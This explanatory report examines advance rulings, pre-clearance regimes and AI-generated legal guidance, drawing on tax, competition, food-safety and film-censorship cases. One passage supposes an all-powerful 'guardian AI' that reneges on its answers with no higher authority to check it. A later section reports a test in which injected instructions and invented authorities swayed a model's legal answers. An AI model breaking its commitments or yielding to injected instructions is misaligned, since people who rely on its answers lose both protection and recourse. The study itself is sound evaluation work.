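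The European Commission enforces the European Union's ban on state aid, which includes tax advantages that a government gives to selected companies. In August 2016 it decided that Ireland's two tax rulings for Apple were illegal aid, because only the Irish branches were capable of earning the profits. It imposed no fine but ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax for 2003 to 2014, plus interest. The Commission could go back only ten years from its first request for information in 2013, so Apple kept any gains from before 2003.

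Ireland did not want the money and appealed, as did Apple. In 2018 Apple put €14.3 billion into a jointly controlled fund to await the outcome. The EU's General Court, a lower court, annulled the Commission's decision in 2020. On 10 September 2024 the EU's highest court overturned that ruling and confirmed the Commission's decision in a final judgment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court*, 2024).

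Ireland and Apple had argued that nobody in 1991 or 2007 could have foreseen the Commission's interpretation. The Court replied that earlier state aid cases had made it foreseeable. It also rejected their argument about legitimate expectations. Governments must notify the Commission of planned aid, and a company normally can't expect to keep aid if the government didn't do so. Ireland had never notified the Commission of either ruling.

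The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Winding up of the Ireland Apple escrow fund* reports that Ireland received €12.68 billion in tax and the remaining €1.57 billion in the fund, about €14.2 billion in total. Another €455 million had already left the fund because other countries taxed part of the same profits. The fund closed on 13 May 2025, 34 years after the first ruling.

Apple was hardly a timid applicant that would have given up a lawful business if it had no ruling. It also lost less than a company that has to pay a penalty. It mainly had to pay the tax it had saved, with interest, which puts it close to the second row of the table. But the way it lost matters to cautious applicants too. Ireland never withdrew its answer and even defended it in court, but the answer failed because another body had the power to overrule it.

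### Rulings that survived

The Commission lost several similar cases. It decided in 2015 that Luxembourg's ruling for Fiat and the Netherlands' ruling for Starbucks were illegal aid, and in 2017 that Luxembourg's ruling for Amazon was too. The EU courts annulled all three decisions. The Commission closed the cases in November 2024 and accepted that the companies had received no selective advantage, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU shuts three tax probes after court rulings* (2024). Foo's *EU top court rejects 250 million EU tax order to Amazon* (2023) reports that Amazon avoided paying €250 million.

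The Commission also lost over Luxembourg's rulings for the energy group Engie. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The European Commission’s review of the tax rulings granted by Luxembourg* (2023), the Commission had misidentified the normal tax rules. To show that a company got special treatment, it has to compare the ruling with the country's own tax law. In Apple's case, the Court found that Irish law required the kind of profit allocation the Commission had used.

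So a tax ruling had a good chance of surviving in these courts if it followed national law. But Fiat had to wait from October 2015 to November 2022 for a final judgment, and Amazon had to wait about six years.

Of these five companies, only Apple lost in the end. That doesn't mean r was 20 percent for an ordinary taxpayer, because the Commission chose these cases from a much larger number of rulings. The chance that it would attack any particular ruling was probably small, but a company with an unusually generous one had more reason to worry.

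### Everyone who can punish

An answer removes the applicant's fear only if it binds every body that could punish the applicant. An SEC staff letter doesn't stop the commissioners or a private plaintiff, and a sanctions license doesn't stop a bank examiner. If the authority that answers never changes its mind, but three other bodies each have an independent 7 percent chance of punishing the plan, the chance that at least one of them will is about 20 percent. That is enough to make asking pointless in the first row of the table.

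One solution is to get an answer from the highest body first. If Ireland had notified the Commission and received its approval, Apple could have claimed a legitimate expectation. But the Commission might well have refused, and an extra approval takes time. Another solution is a statute like the Portal-to-Portal Act, which makes one authority's written answer a defense against everyone. That gives the authority a lot of power over people who weren't consulted. Had Ireland's answer bound the Commission, Ireland could have given Apple an advantage that harmed its competitors, and nobody could have corrected it.

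### A policy that kept changing

Even an authority that binds only itself may soon withdraw its commitment. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a policy on no-action letters in 2016, loosened it in 2019 and rescinded it in 2022. In January 2025 it issued a new policy, promising not to take supervisory or enforcement action against a product described in an approved letter, according to America's Credit Unions' *CFPB withdraws interpretive rules, advisory opinions, policy statements, more*. The bureau withdrew that policy in May 2025, under new leadership.

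The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents. RegReport's *Acting CFPB head Vought rescinds 67 guidance documents issued since 2011* (2025) quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final" and that the bureau should not rely on the documents while it reviews them. In December 2025 the GAO's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) reported the withdrawal to Congress as a major rule, effective 12 May 2025.

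In 2017 the bureau gave its first letter to Upstart, a company that uses AI to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Besides credit history, its model considered information such as education and employment, which raised doubts that it might discriminate unlawfully. Upstart received a new letter in 2020. In 2022 it wanted to make substantial changes to its model, which the bureau needed time to review. Upstart asked the bureau to end the letter so that it could make the changes sooner, and the bureau agreed.

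So the bureau didn't break its promise to Upstart. The letter protected the product as described, and Upstart was changing it faster than the bureau could check. A letter can lead a company like that to hold back improvements, which is also a loss of lawful activity. The repeated policy changes are a problem for other companies. A lender that needs two years to develop a product can't rely on a procedure that may end in four months, even if the bureau honors every letter it has already issued.

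### Why keep the power to revoke?

If an authority could never take back an answer, it would sometimes have to let serious harm continue. Suppose it approves a chemical depot, and later research shows that the vapor makes the neighbors ill. Nobody was at fault, because the research is new. In another case, the official may have misread the rule. Either way, the neighbors never asked for the ruling, and it seems wrong to let them be harmed so that the owner can have certainty.

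Compensation is one compromise. In the last row of the table, the owner invests 20 and earns 3 a year for ten years. If the authority closes the depot after five years, the owner loses 15 in future income. If closing it spares the neighbors harm of 60, the authority can pay the owner 15 and still leave society better off. If the remaining harm is only 8, the authority should let the depot run and perhaps compensate the neighbors.

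Paying for revocations also gives the authority a reason to get the answer right the first time. But the money comes from taxpayers, and the Supreme Court's worry that agencies will give less advice applies here too. Full compensation can make an owner careless. Someone who gets everything back if the depot closes has no reason to build a smaller one, even when early research suggests a danger. The authority could limit this by paying only for what the owner reasonably spent before knowing of the problem.

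An expiry date is simpler because nobody has to prove a mistake. The authority honors its answer for a fixed period and then reviews it. But the period has to be long enough for the investment to pay off. A five-year ruling, like those in Luxembourg since 2015, would guarantee the depot's owner only 15 on an investment of 20, while a seven-year ruling would guarantee 21. An owner who can't count on renewal will also stop investing as the expiry date approaches.

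These compromises work best together. The authority could promise never to punish anyone for what they did under an honest answer, set a term that covers the usual investment, and pay compensation if it has to revoke the answer early to stop a serious harm. The authority would then keep its power to stop harm, but without the large sanction that causes most of the damage in the example.

### An authority with nobody above it

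All these protections need someone to enforce them. Ireland had to obey the Court of Justice, and a British tax official has to obey a judge. The highest authority in a system has nobody above it, so it has to hold itself to its word. In Richmond's case, the US government argued that nobody can sue it without its consent. Congress often gives that consent, but it could take it back.

A supreme authority may still keep its promises because it benefits from people's trust. Suppose trust is worth 3 a year to it, because people carry out useful plans when they believe its answers, and it values each year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's. The benefits from next year onward are then worth 27 today. If breaking a promise would destroy that trust, the authority will keep the promise if it would lose less than 27 by doing so and break it if it would lose more, so its promises are least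 reliable when it has the most to lose by keeping them.

A guardian AI would be an extreme case. A government needs taxes and investment, so it suffers when people stop trusting it. An AI with overwhelming power might need nothing from them. Its reputation would then restrain it only if it cared whether people felt free to act. Its designers could try to give it the goal of honoring its past answers, but if they failed, people would have no court to turn to.

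The authority could at least make a promise that is easy to keep. A guardian AI that exists to prevent a few serious harms does not need to punish people who acted honestly on its answer. It could stop a plan that turned out to be dangerous and let them keep what they had already gained. An applicant would then risk only the future income from the plan, as in the last two rows of the table, and could accept a much higher chance of reversal than someone facing a sanction of 50.

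## When does the chance to ask become a duty to ask?

A taxpayer can carry out a plan without asking for an advance ruling. People lose that choice if the law requires approval first, or if customers and officials treat approval as required. They then have to wait for an answer even when they are sure their plan is lawful, so a procedure meant to help cautious people act can delay people who would have acted without it.

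### Europe's notification system

The 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community prohibited agreements between firms that restrict competition and affect trade between member states. It allowed an exception for agreements with enough economic benefits, but didn't specify whether firms could rely on the exception themselves or needed permission first. A 1962 law, Regulation 17, required permission. Only the European Commission could grant an exemption, and it could backdate one only to the date when the firms notified it of their agreement.

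Firms were never legally required to notify their agreements, as the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) explains. Suppose a Belgian and a French brewer agreed to share a warehouse and delivery trucks, and promised not to carry beer for each other's rivals. The agreement restricted competition a little but made beer cheaper. If it needed an exemption and the brewers didn't notify it, it was void however much it helped beer drinkers. Neither brewer could then enforce it in court, so they lost most of the benefit of having a contract. Notifying also gave firms immunity from fines.

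So many firms notified that by 1967, about four years after the system took effect, the Commission had 37,450 cases. To grant a formal exemption, it had to investigate, consult an advisory committee, and publish both a notice and the decision in every official language (11 by 1999).

From the early 1970s the Commission therefore sent most applicants a comfort letter instead, in which a director in its competition department wrote that the agreement either didn't fall under the prohibition or qualified for an exemption. By the late 1990s it was sending 150 to 200 of these letters a year. Even at 200 a year, answering the cases of 1967 one by one would have taken 187 years. The Commission was closing more than 90 percent of notifications with a letter or by simply filing them away.

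The Commission reduced the load further with general rules. It announced that it would ignore agreements with negligible effects, and it issued block exemptions, which are safe harbors for whole categories of agreement, such as franchise agreements.

Comfort letters were quick, but in 1980 the Court of Justice ruled that they didn't bind national courts, which could only take them into account. A firm had to ask to get a binding exemption, but it usually received a nonbinding opinion.

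### Why the Commission gave up its monopoly

In 1999 the Commission proposed abolishing the notification system. It argued that notification no longer uncovered the most harmful agreements. In more than 35 years, it had only nine times prohibited a notified agreement that no one had complained about. Firms that secretly fixed prices had no reason to tell the Commission. Other firms' notifications kept officials busy, and only 13 percent of new cases between 1988 and 1998 began on the Commission's own initiative. An advisory body, the Economic and Social Committee, had warned of this in 1961.

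The nine prohibitions probably understate what notification achieved. They exclude cases in which a rival complained, and some firms may have made their agreements less restrictive to get a letter. The Commission also had an interest in giving up the work. Still, a duty to ask will always fall mainly on people willing to obey it.

Some firms also used notification to obstruct other authorities. Only the Commission could grant an exemption, so a firm facing a case in its own country could notify the agreement to the Commission. Once the Commission opened proceedings, the national competition authority lost its power over the case, and a national court could suspend its case until the Commission decided.

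One suggested reform was to treat silence as consent. Some block exemptions already did this for agreements they neither exempted nor prohibited, which became exempt if the firms notified them and the Commission didn't object within six months. The Commission refused to extend this to all agreements because it expected even more notifications and didn't have the staff to check them in time. An authority with too few staff has to choose between approving harmful plans by default and making harmless ones wait.

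### What firms gained and lost

According to Steinvorth's *European Commission Changes its Policy on Providing Guidance* (2022), the new system took effect on 1 May 2004. Firms now judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the conditions for the exception. If it does, it is valid from the day they sign it, and a national court can enforce it immediately. The two brewers no longer have to pay for a notification or wait for a letter.

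Firms also can no longer get immunity from fines by notifying. Suppose a notification would have cost them 1 and removed all risk, while a fine would cost them 100. If they think there is a 0.5 percent chance of a fine, self-assessment costs them 0.5 on average, so they are better off. At 2 percent it costs them 2, and they would rather have notified. The reform helped firms with familiar agreements but may have hurt those with unusual ones.

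The Commission expected most firms to be in the first group, because decades of decisions had clarified the law and the Commission planned broader block exemptions. In its five-year review, the European Commission (2009) reports more enforcement decisions than in earlier periods. This supports the claim that officials had more time for serious cases, but it doesn't show how many lawful agreements firms dropped because they could no longer get an answer.

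In 2004, the Commission began offering informal guidance letters on new questions. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Competition*, it never issued one under that policy. It did send a couple of comfort letters during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Noerr's *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* suggests that this experience persuaded the Commission that businesses needed more help than it had expected.

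The European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) relaxed the conditions for seeking guidance in October 2022. A firm must still show that its question is new and that existing guidance doesn't answer it. The Commission must also decide that the question is worth answering. Meeting these conditions allows a firm to apply but doesn't entitle it to a letter (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, *The revised informal guidance regime brings little to the table if any*, 2022).

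The first two letters under the new notice came on 9 July 2025, almost three years later (Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025)). One concerned a plan for competitors to reduce carbon emissions in ports by buying equipment together and setting technical standards for it. The other allowed a group of companies including BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen to negotiate jointly for licenses to mobile communications patents. The German competition authority had said in June 2024 that it would tolerate this group, according to Noerr's *Update on licensing negotiation groups* (2025), so the companies already had some certainty.

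Firms in Europe once had to ask the authority about far too many agreements. For two decades after that duty ended, they could hardly get an answer at all. The authority could have ended the duty and still kept a modest voluntary service for firms that wanted one, though it would have had to limit the number of applications somehow, perhaps with a fee.

### A voluntary procedure that everyone uses

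The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has run a consultation program for genetically engineered crops since the 1990s. A developer can meet with officials early to discuss what data it will need. It later submits a summary of its own safety assessment, which the FDA checks for unresolved problems, such as a new toxin or allergen. If none remain, the agency writes that it has no further questions and reminds the developer that it is still legally responsible for the food, according to the FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties*.

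Allergens are a good reason to have someone check. A company once put a gene from the Brazil nut into soybeans to improve their protein for animal feed. Its tests showed that people with Brazil nut allergies were also allergic to the soybeans, so the company never sold them. Someone eating soy would have had no way to detect the danger.

The law doesn't require developers of genetically engineered foods to consult the FDA, but the agency believed that every developer with such a food on the US market had consulted it first, according to its *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001). The notice counted more than 45 completed consultations, and Daily Intake's *FDA encourages participation in voluntary plant biotechnology consultation program* (2019) put the total at 184 by April 2019. A spokeswoman for the food industry said there was "not a single biotech company that doesn't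 treat the process as mandatory," in a news report that GMWatch reposted as *FDA critics cite food safety concerns* (2005). Her employer may have wanted to show that voluntary oversight was enough, but her claim fits the FDA's account.

Nearly every developer would consult without any pressure, so universal participation doesn't prove that anyone forced them to. In the earlier model, asking is better than acting without an answer when p(qS − B) exceeds c. Taxpayers can often count on a low chance of detection, q, but a company can't sell a new crop to farmers across the country in secret, so its q is close to 1. The sanction, S, is also large, because the company could lose the crop and its reputation. If S is 500, the crop's value, B, is 10 and consulting costs c = 1, a developer will want to consult whenever it thinks the chance that the food is unlawful, p, is above about 0.2 percent.

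Pressure would explain why even a developer with no doubts about its crop takes part, and there are some signs of it. In describing a related program for testing new proteins, the FDA writes that it "anticipates" that a developer will consult before selling a new genetically engineered plant. A company may take that as more than a suggestion because the FDA can ask for its product to be seized.

The letter also has commercial value. Cochran, in *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods*, describes it as a credential that the developer has met the "prevailing standard of care." Once all of a company's competitors have a letter, buyers may wonder why it doesn't. Suppose buyers pay 5 less for a crop without a letter, and getting one costs 1. Even a developer that is certain its food is safe will spend the 1 to avoid losing 5, without any official having to punish it for not asking.

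The best test would be what happened to a developer that skipped the consultation, but if the FDA is right that nobody on the market had skipped it, no such case existed by 2001. The totals also leave out developers that gave up before reaching the market. The first 45 consultations covered only 11 crops and nine general types of modification, but this may be due more to which modifications were profitable than to the burden of consulting.

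In 2001 the FDA proposed to make the procedure a legal duty, requiring developers to notify it at least 120 days before selling a new food. It did so because it expected future crops to be more complicated and more of them to come from abroad, and because some of the public doubted that firms would keep consulting. It didn't argue that companies had been evading the voluntary program. The FDA could also have extended its review by another 120 days, during which it would expect the food to stay off the market, so a developer might have waited eight months without the agency having found anything wrong.

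The proposal never replaced the voluntary program. CSPI, a US consumer group, has asked the FDA to go further and approve each crop after public comment and its own detailed assessment. Its argument has some force because consumers would suffer from a mistake and can't check the crop themselves. The FDA has moved in the other direction for genome-edited crops. Since 2024, if foods from these crops don't raise particular safety questions, it has offered voluntary meetings that are less thorough than a consultation.

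### Why free speech law distrusts permission

A prior restraint stops people from saying or publishing something until an official or court allows it. American courts are more suspicious of it than of punishment after publication, even for the same words or pictures.

The best-known case on film licensing is the US Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film except newsreels to a board of censors. Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without submitting it, and a court convicted him. The state admitted that the board would have licensed the film, so his only offense was failing to submit it.

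The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It reasoned that a prosecutor has to bring a case against someone who shows an obscene film, while a cinema owner who needs a license has to apply for it and, if the board refuses, go to court to defend the film. The board also exists to censor, so it may care less about free expression than an independent court would. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in all three reported cases. That is a poor record, though three cases are few and the count omits refusals that nobody appealed.

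Delay made matters worse. The board had no deadline, and in the only reported case that gives dates, the film's owner waited four months for a first court decision and six for a final one. A cinema might not earn enough from one film to justify a lawsuit, and in 1965 its distributor could show the film without a license in most of the country, so neither might think it worthwhile to challenge the board's mistake.

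The Court didn't ban film licensing. It required three safeguards:

- The censor has to prove that the law doesn't protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it. Any ban before the court decides may only preserve the existing situation, for as short a time as possible.
- The procedure must lead to a prompt final decision by a court.

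Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, agreed with the result but would have abolished film censorship altogether, however quick the procedure.

### When a license frightens people less than a penalty

Vague penalties also silence people. A cinema owner may prefer to submit a film to a licensing board and risk having to cancel the showing, rather than guess what a criminal law allows and risk jail. Cinemas could therefore show more lawful films under a quick, accurate board than under a harsh, vague law with nobody to ask.

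The table tests this argument with the figures from the earlier tax example. A film is worth 10 to the owner, showing an unlawful one brings a penalty of 50, and submitting a film to the board costs 1. The authorities always notice a public showing. The board is cautious, so it refuses every unlawful film and half the lawful ones.

| Chance that the film is unlawful | Penalty only, with nobody to ask | Free to ask | Must ask |
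|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Shows it: 9.5 | Shows it: 9.5 | Asks: 3.95 |
| 10% | Shows it: 5 | Shows it: 5 | Asks: 3.5 |
| 30% | Drops it: 0 | Asks: 2.5 | Asks: 2.5 |

The argument holds for the most nervous owner, who would otherwise drop the film, but a compulsory license leaves the other two worse off. If the board never refused a lawful film, asking would be worth 8.9, 8 and 6 to the three owners, so compulsion would hurt only the most confident one, and only slightly. Maryland's board was far less dependable, since some of its decisions were reversed and it had no deadline.

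For all three owners, being free to ask is at least as good as either alternative, so advance review can reduce fear without being mandatory. A duty to ask needs a different justification, such as protecting the public from owners who are confident but wrong. That reason is stronger for a dangerous food than for a film, because a court can punish the cinema owner afterward but can't undo an allergic reaction.

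### Five questions to ask of any procedure

The two cases and *Freedman* suggest a short test of whether pre-clearance leaves people free to decide for themselves.

| Question | European notification, 1962–2004 | US crop consultation |
|---|---|---|
| May people act without asking? | Yes, but an agreement that needed an exemption was void | Yes, though some new food additives need approval |
| Does silence count as permission? | Only under some block exemptions, after six months | No, but most developers don't need permission |
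| Do people suffer for not asking? | Yes, they lost enforceable contracts and immunity from fines | Not by law, but buyers and officials may think less of them |
| Must the authority justify a refusal? | It published formal decisions, but few cases reached one | It raises specific problems but doesn't formally refuse |
| Can people appeal? | Yes, against a formal decision | They have no refusal to appeal, but can sell the food and defend it in court |

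The European system did badly on the first three questions. It looked better on the last two, but only about 6 percent of the cases the Commission closed ended in a formal decision, and a firm that received no decision had nothing to appeal. A right to reasons and an appeal therefore helps little without a deadline for the decision, which is why *Freedman* requires the censor to act within a fixed time.

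The crop consultation does better because the developer keeps the legal right to go ahead. The FDA said in 2001 that its main remedies were seizure, an injunction and prosecution, so if it objects, it has to make its case to a court. The 2001 proposal would have required developers to notify the agency before selling.

A duty to ask is easier to justify for plans that are hard to undo or could cause irreversible harm than for a delivery contract that the partners can cancel next month. When the Commission proposed to abolish notification, it still wanted to keep advance approval for large manufacturing joint ventures, because they are hard to take apart once the partners have combined their factories.

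The third question is the hardest for an authority to address, because buyers can make a voluntary letter compulsory by demanding one. Keeping applications secret wouldn't solve this, since companies with a letter could still show it to customers. A safe harbor for routine cases might solve it. If the FDA published conditions under which a familiar modification raised no concerns, a developer could show buyers that its crop met them, as European firms already do with block exemptions, and wouldn't need a letter to reassure them.

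## Can a machine give reliable answers about what is permitted?

The European Commission gave up its notification system partly because its staff could never have answered everyone. A computer program can answer millions of questions a year at almost no extra cost. Several US agencies already use programs to explain the law to the public, but the programs give informal advice rather than rulings.

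### Programs already in use

The IRS opened its Interactive Tax Assistant to the public in 2010. A taxpayer picks a topic, such as whether a scholarship is taxable, works through a fixed series of questions and gets an answer about their own case. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) reports that the program covered 55 topics in January 2021. It received more than five million visits in 2020, when the pandemic closed IRS offices, and gets about half that in a normal year. The US immigration service has a similar program called Emma, which lets people type questions in their own words and has handled more than 35 million of them.

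Lawsky explains in *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* that these programs use what a person enters to select text that someone wrote in advance. The tax program therefore gives consistent answers, which was its original purpose. The IRS built an internal version in 2008 because its telephone staff had been giving taxpayers conflicting answers.

A machine is less dependable when the law is unsettled or depends on details. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2025) use the title word for a government's habit of explaining complicated law as if it were simple, without acknowledging the complexity or simplifying the law itself. Their example is a car salesman who wants to deduct the cost of a business degree. He answers that his job doesn't require one, and after a few more questions the program's answer is that the cost is deductible. But the IRS has often fought such deductions in court,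 winning some cases and losing others. The program's answer leaves this out, and its questions don't cover why he wants the degree.

Errors in the other direction can cause overcompliance. Suppose a student gets a swimming scholarship that requires her to compete and to appear at fundraising events. Her parents tell a program that the whole scholarship is payment for required services, and the program classifies it as taxable. Under a published IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is tax-free if the university wouldn't cancel it when the student can't take part, for instance because of an injury. The program never prompts the parents for this information, so the family may pay tax it doesn't owe.

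Emma could have had a similar effect during the pandemic. A permanent resident who had spent over a year in Canada would have read that absences of less than a year usually don't affect a person's status, which implies that her longer absence might. Emma's answer didn't mention that border officers could take the pandemic into account, so the resident might not have tried to come home.

Blank and Osofsky found these problems by using the programs and interviewing the officials who run them. They didn't interview users, so their study doesn't show how many people act on the answers. They argue that many people do, because those people can't afford a lawyer. But the officials thought that people didn't or couldn't rely on the answers, and showed little concern that an answer might fit someone's situation badly.

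Legally, the officials are mostly right about reliance. The tax program's answers don't bind the IRS, and they aren't among the authorities the salesman could cite to show a reasonable basis for his deduction and avoid a negligence penalty. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, notes that people misled by informal guidance have little legal recourse. The salesman might also struggle to prove what the program told him, because no agency in the study published an archive of changes to its answers.

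Blank and Osofsky recommend that agencies let people download a record of their session and use it as a defense against penalties. They would also let people hold the agency to general statements that don't depend on the user's answers. The penalty defense seems like a good compromise, because the IRS could still collect the correct tax but would no longer punish people for honest mistakes.

### A separate instruction for every situation

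Other scholars want machines to do much more than explain existing law. In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) note that a speed limit of 50 miles an hour is clear but takes no account of the weather, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed suits any weather but leaves drivers unsure how fast they may go. They propose that lawmakers state a goal and machines translate it into a vast catalog of "microdirectives", which are simple commands, one for each situation. A driver's dashboard might show a limit of 43 in heavy rain and 61 on a dry evening.

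This would remove both the doubt and the bunching that safe harbors cause. In the earlier example of five firms, a safe harbor put four of them at an activity level of 4.5. The best level for a firm with keenness k is k/2, so microdirectives could set the five firms' limits at 1.5, 4, 5, 6 and 7.

But the machine would need to know k, the amount each firm gains from its plan. Sensors can't measure this gain the way they measure rain, and Lang assumed that an authority can't observe it. A firm that learned how the system worked would overstate it.

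Alarie (2016), in *The Path of the Law*, introduced the related idea of a legal singularity, in which better data and prediction largely eliminate legal uncertainty. Aidid and Alarie, in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better*, define it as a future in which technology keeps the law "functionally complete," meaning that practically any legal question has an immediate and just answer. They expect the law to become far more complex but easier for people to find out, according to the University of Toronto's *The Legal Singularity*. Like the tax program, this technology would give simple answers about complicated law, but its answers would be correct.

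Their main evidence is a set of models that predict how US courts will apply the economic substance doctrine, which denies tax benefits to deals that do little except save tax. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026), a critical paper on their book, reports that the models are right more than 90 percent of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the government wins. If the government won 85 percent of these cases, a model that always picked the government would be right 85 percent of the time. Alarie also has a commercial interest in the idea because he heads Blue J, which sells AI tax research.

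### Objections and replies

Markou argues that law adapts through uncertainty. Courts sometimes break with precedent when they apply old rules to new facts, but a model trained on past decisions can only continue their pattern. A judgment that overturns a whole line of cases would barely change the model, because it is only one new data point. Such a model might well have approved Evelyn Gregory's scheme in the 1930s, since every step fit the wording of the law.

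According to Markou, Aidid and Alarie reply that critics like him defend complexity for its own sake, to the detriment of ordinary people whose lives depend on the outcome. They point to evidence that judges' errors particularly affect women and people of color. They also say that computational law uses the same established rules and facts as traditional legal reasoning.

The reply shows that courts are flawed, which Markou accepts, but it doesn't show how anyone would change a settled answer. His objection matters less if people can ignore the machine and go to court. Even then, if nearly everyone followed the machine's answers, few cases would reach a judge and it would have little new to learn from.

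Markou also doubts that discretion would disappear. Someone would still have to choose the training data, set the thresholds and deal with exceptions, and these choices are harder to challenge than a judgment.

Weber (2021), in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, argues that the legal singularity would undermine the rule of law. Markou describes Weber's concern as one about predictability, which restrains officials, and universality, meaning that the law addresses everyone alike. Aidid and Alarie answer that most people can't find out what the law requires today, and that the law already treats people differently, for example in tax. The first point is convincing to anyone who has dealt with the law without a lawyer. The second is less reassuring about microdirectives, because two drivers shown different speed limits on the same road can't tell whether the difference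 is due to their brakes or a bias in the system.

People may also stop judging for themselves. A driver who has followed the number on the dashboard for years may be poor at choosing a safe speed when the display fails. Aidid and Alarie instead expect people to understand the law better, and list "universal legal literacy" among the benefits. The effect depends largely on whether the answers come with reasons. Parents who learn why a scholarship is tax-free can work out the answer for their next child without asking again.

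Finally, a machine can repeat one mistake everywhere. If the tax program were wrong on 1 percent of its visits, it would give about 25,000 wrong answers in a normal year. Human officials probably make more mistakes, but not all the same ones. But once the agency knows about an error in the program, it can correct it for everyone in a day.

### How accurate are current models?

Unlike the government programs, a large language model can respond to facts that nobody planned for. Tax returns are a good test because each has a correct answer. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) found that the best models correctly calculated fewer than a third of a simplified set of federal returns, even when given all the necessary information.

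Newer models do better. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) used accountant-written returns from the same benchmark, for the 2025 tax year. It compared models that calculated each return directly with models that first turned the tax forms and instructions into a program to do the calculations. The table gives the percentage of returns that were entirely correct.

| Model | Direct | Direct, with web search | Program, first draft | Program, after general debugging | Program, after line-by-line repair |
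|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | Not reported | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |

The last column shows the researchers' own method, which compares each line of a form with the correct value on a separate set of practice returns and has the model rewrite any line that is wrong. General debugging did as well or better for all four models, so most of the benefit seems to come from writing a program and testing it, regardless of how errors are fixed.

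The paper describes 51 test returns, but the percentages fit 50 returns in the first two columns and 40 in the others. With so few returns, small differences between columns mean little, and even a perfect score on 40 returns is compatible with a true error rate of about 7 percent.

A long calculation can also go wrong at many steps. With web search, GPT-6 got 89 percent of individual lines right but only 66 percent of whole returns. An answer about permission can fail in the same way, because a plan usually has to meet several conditions and a mistake about one can reverse the answer.

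These tests measure how well a model calculates from complete facts, using instructions that the IRS wrote for ordinary taxpayers. They don't show whether a model can decide if a spin-off has a genuine business purpose. But many nervous people have simpler questions, about a threshold or a deadline. The IRS generally won't rule on these "comfort" questions, and a tested program could probably answer many of them. It could also run the same way every time, and outsiders could inspect it.

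### When the law needs interpreting

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested interpretation more directly, using Chinese criminal law and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. The researchers altered the facts of cases and checked whether the model's choice of statutes changed when it should. For example, changing an intentional act to a careless one should usually change which statutes apply, while changing the defendant's education shouldn't.

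The model had trouble distinguishing similar offenses, such as theft and fraud. When one of these easily confused statutes applied, it picked exactly the right statutes 59 percent of the time. The researchers then added a system in which one AI agent argued for the prosecution and another for the defense, while a logic program checked whether the facts met each statute's conditions. That raised the figure to 89 percent, at a cost of about eight cents a case. The researchers acknowledge that the system can't yet handle case law or deliberately vague rules, which are the rules people most often need help with.

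They also inserted misleading material, such as invented legal authorities, irrelevant expert opinions and instructions to reach a particular verdict. None of it should have changed the answer, but GPT-5.2 kept its original answer in only 6 percent of cases, and in 26 percent with the added checks. Because this material was designed to mislead, the figures don't measure the effect of ordinary rewording, but they are a warning for any system in which applicants describe their own plans.

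The evidence on ordinary rewording comes from outside law. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions reworded without changing their meaning. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it did not reveal that models often switched between right and wrong answers on individual questions, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23 percent.

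If legal answers are just as unstable, a cautious person who asks twice may get a yes and a no and be as worried as before. Faghih and colleagues found that having the model rephrase the question itself recovered part of the lost accuracy. If each of five versions had an 80 percent chance of a correct answer and the errors were independent, the majority answer would be right 94 percent of the time. But if the model has the rule wrong, it will probably give the same wrong answer to all five versions.

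People also leave out facts or describe their problem in the wrong legal terms. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may base its answer on a user's mistaken idea of the law. The paper cites a 2024 study in which models invented information in 58 to 88 percent of answers about federal court cases. Those models are long out of date, but the paper notes that prominent law firms were still filing documents with AI errors in April 2026.

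Some legal questions have no settled answer. If a park bans vehicles, lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether that includes an ambulance. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the danger that a model will give one reading and hide the disagreement, much as the tax program did with the business degree. This is a problem for judges as well as the public. The paper reports that US appeals judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping." For someone planning ahead, the most useful reply to an open question may be that the law is unsettled and that only a ruling will make the plan safe.

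### Who signs the official answer?

Tax authorities already use AI widely. OECD slides list five uses, including virtual assistants and help for officials making decisions, each reported by 41 to 75 percent of tax administrations. These uses differ from issuing a ruling, and several authorities have said publicly that people remain in charge of decisions.

*IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Valdez, 2026) reports that the IRS told its staff in February 2026 not to use generative AI to make binding determinations and not to enter sensitive taxpayer data into it. The first restriction appears to cover private letter rulings, since they normally bind the IRS. The second would make it hard even to draft a ruling with AI, because a request is full of details about the applicant's business. Staff could presumably still use AI for general research.

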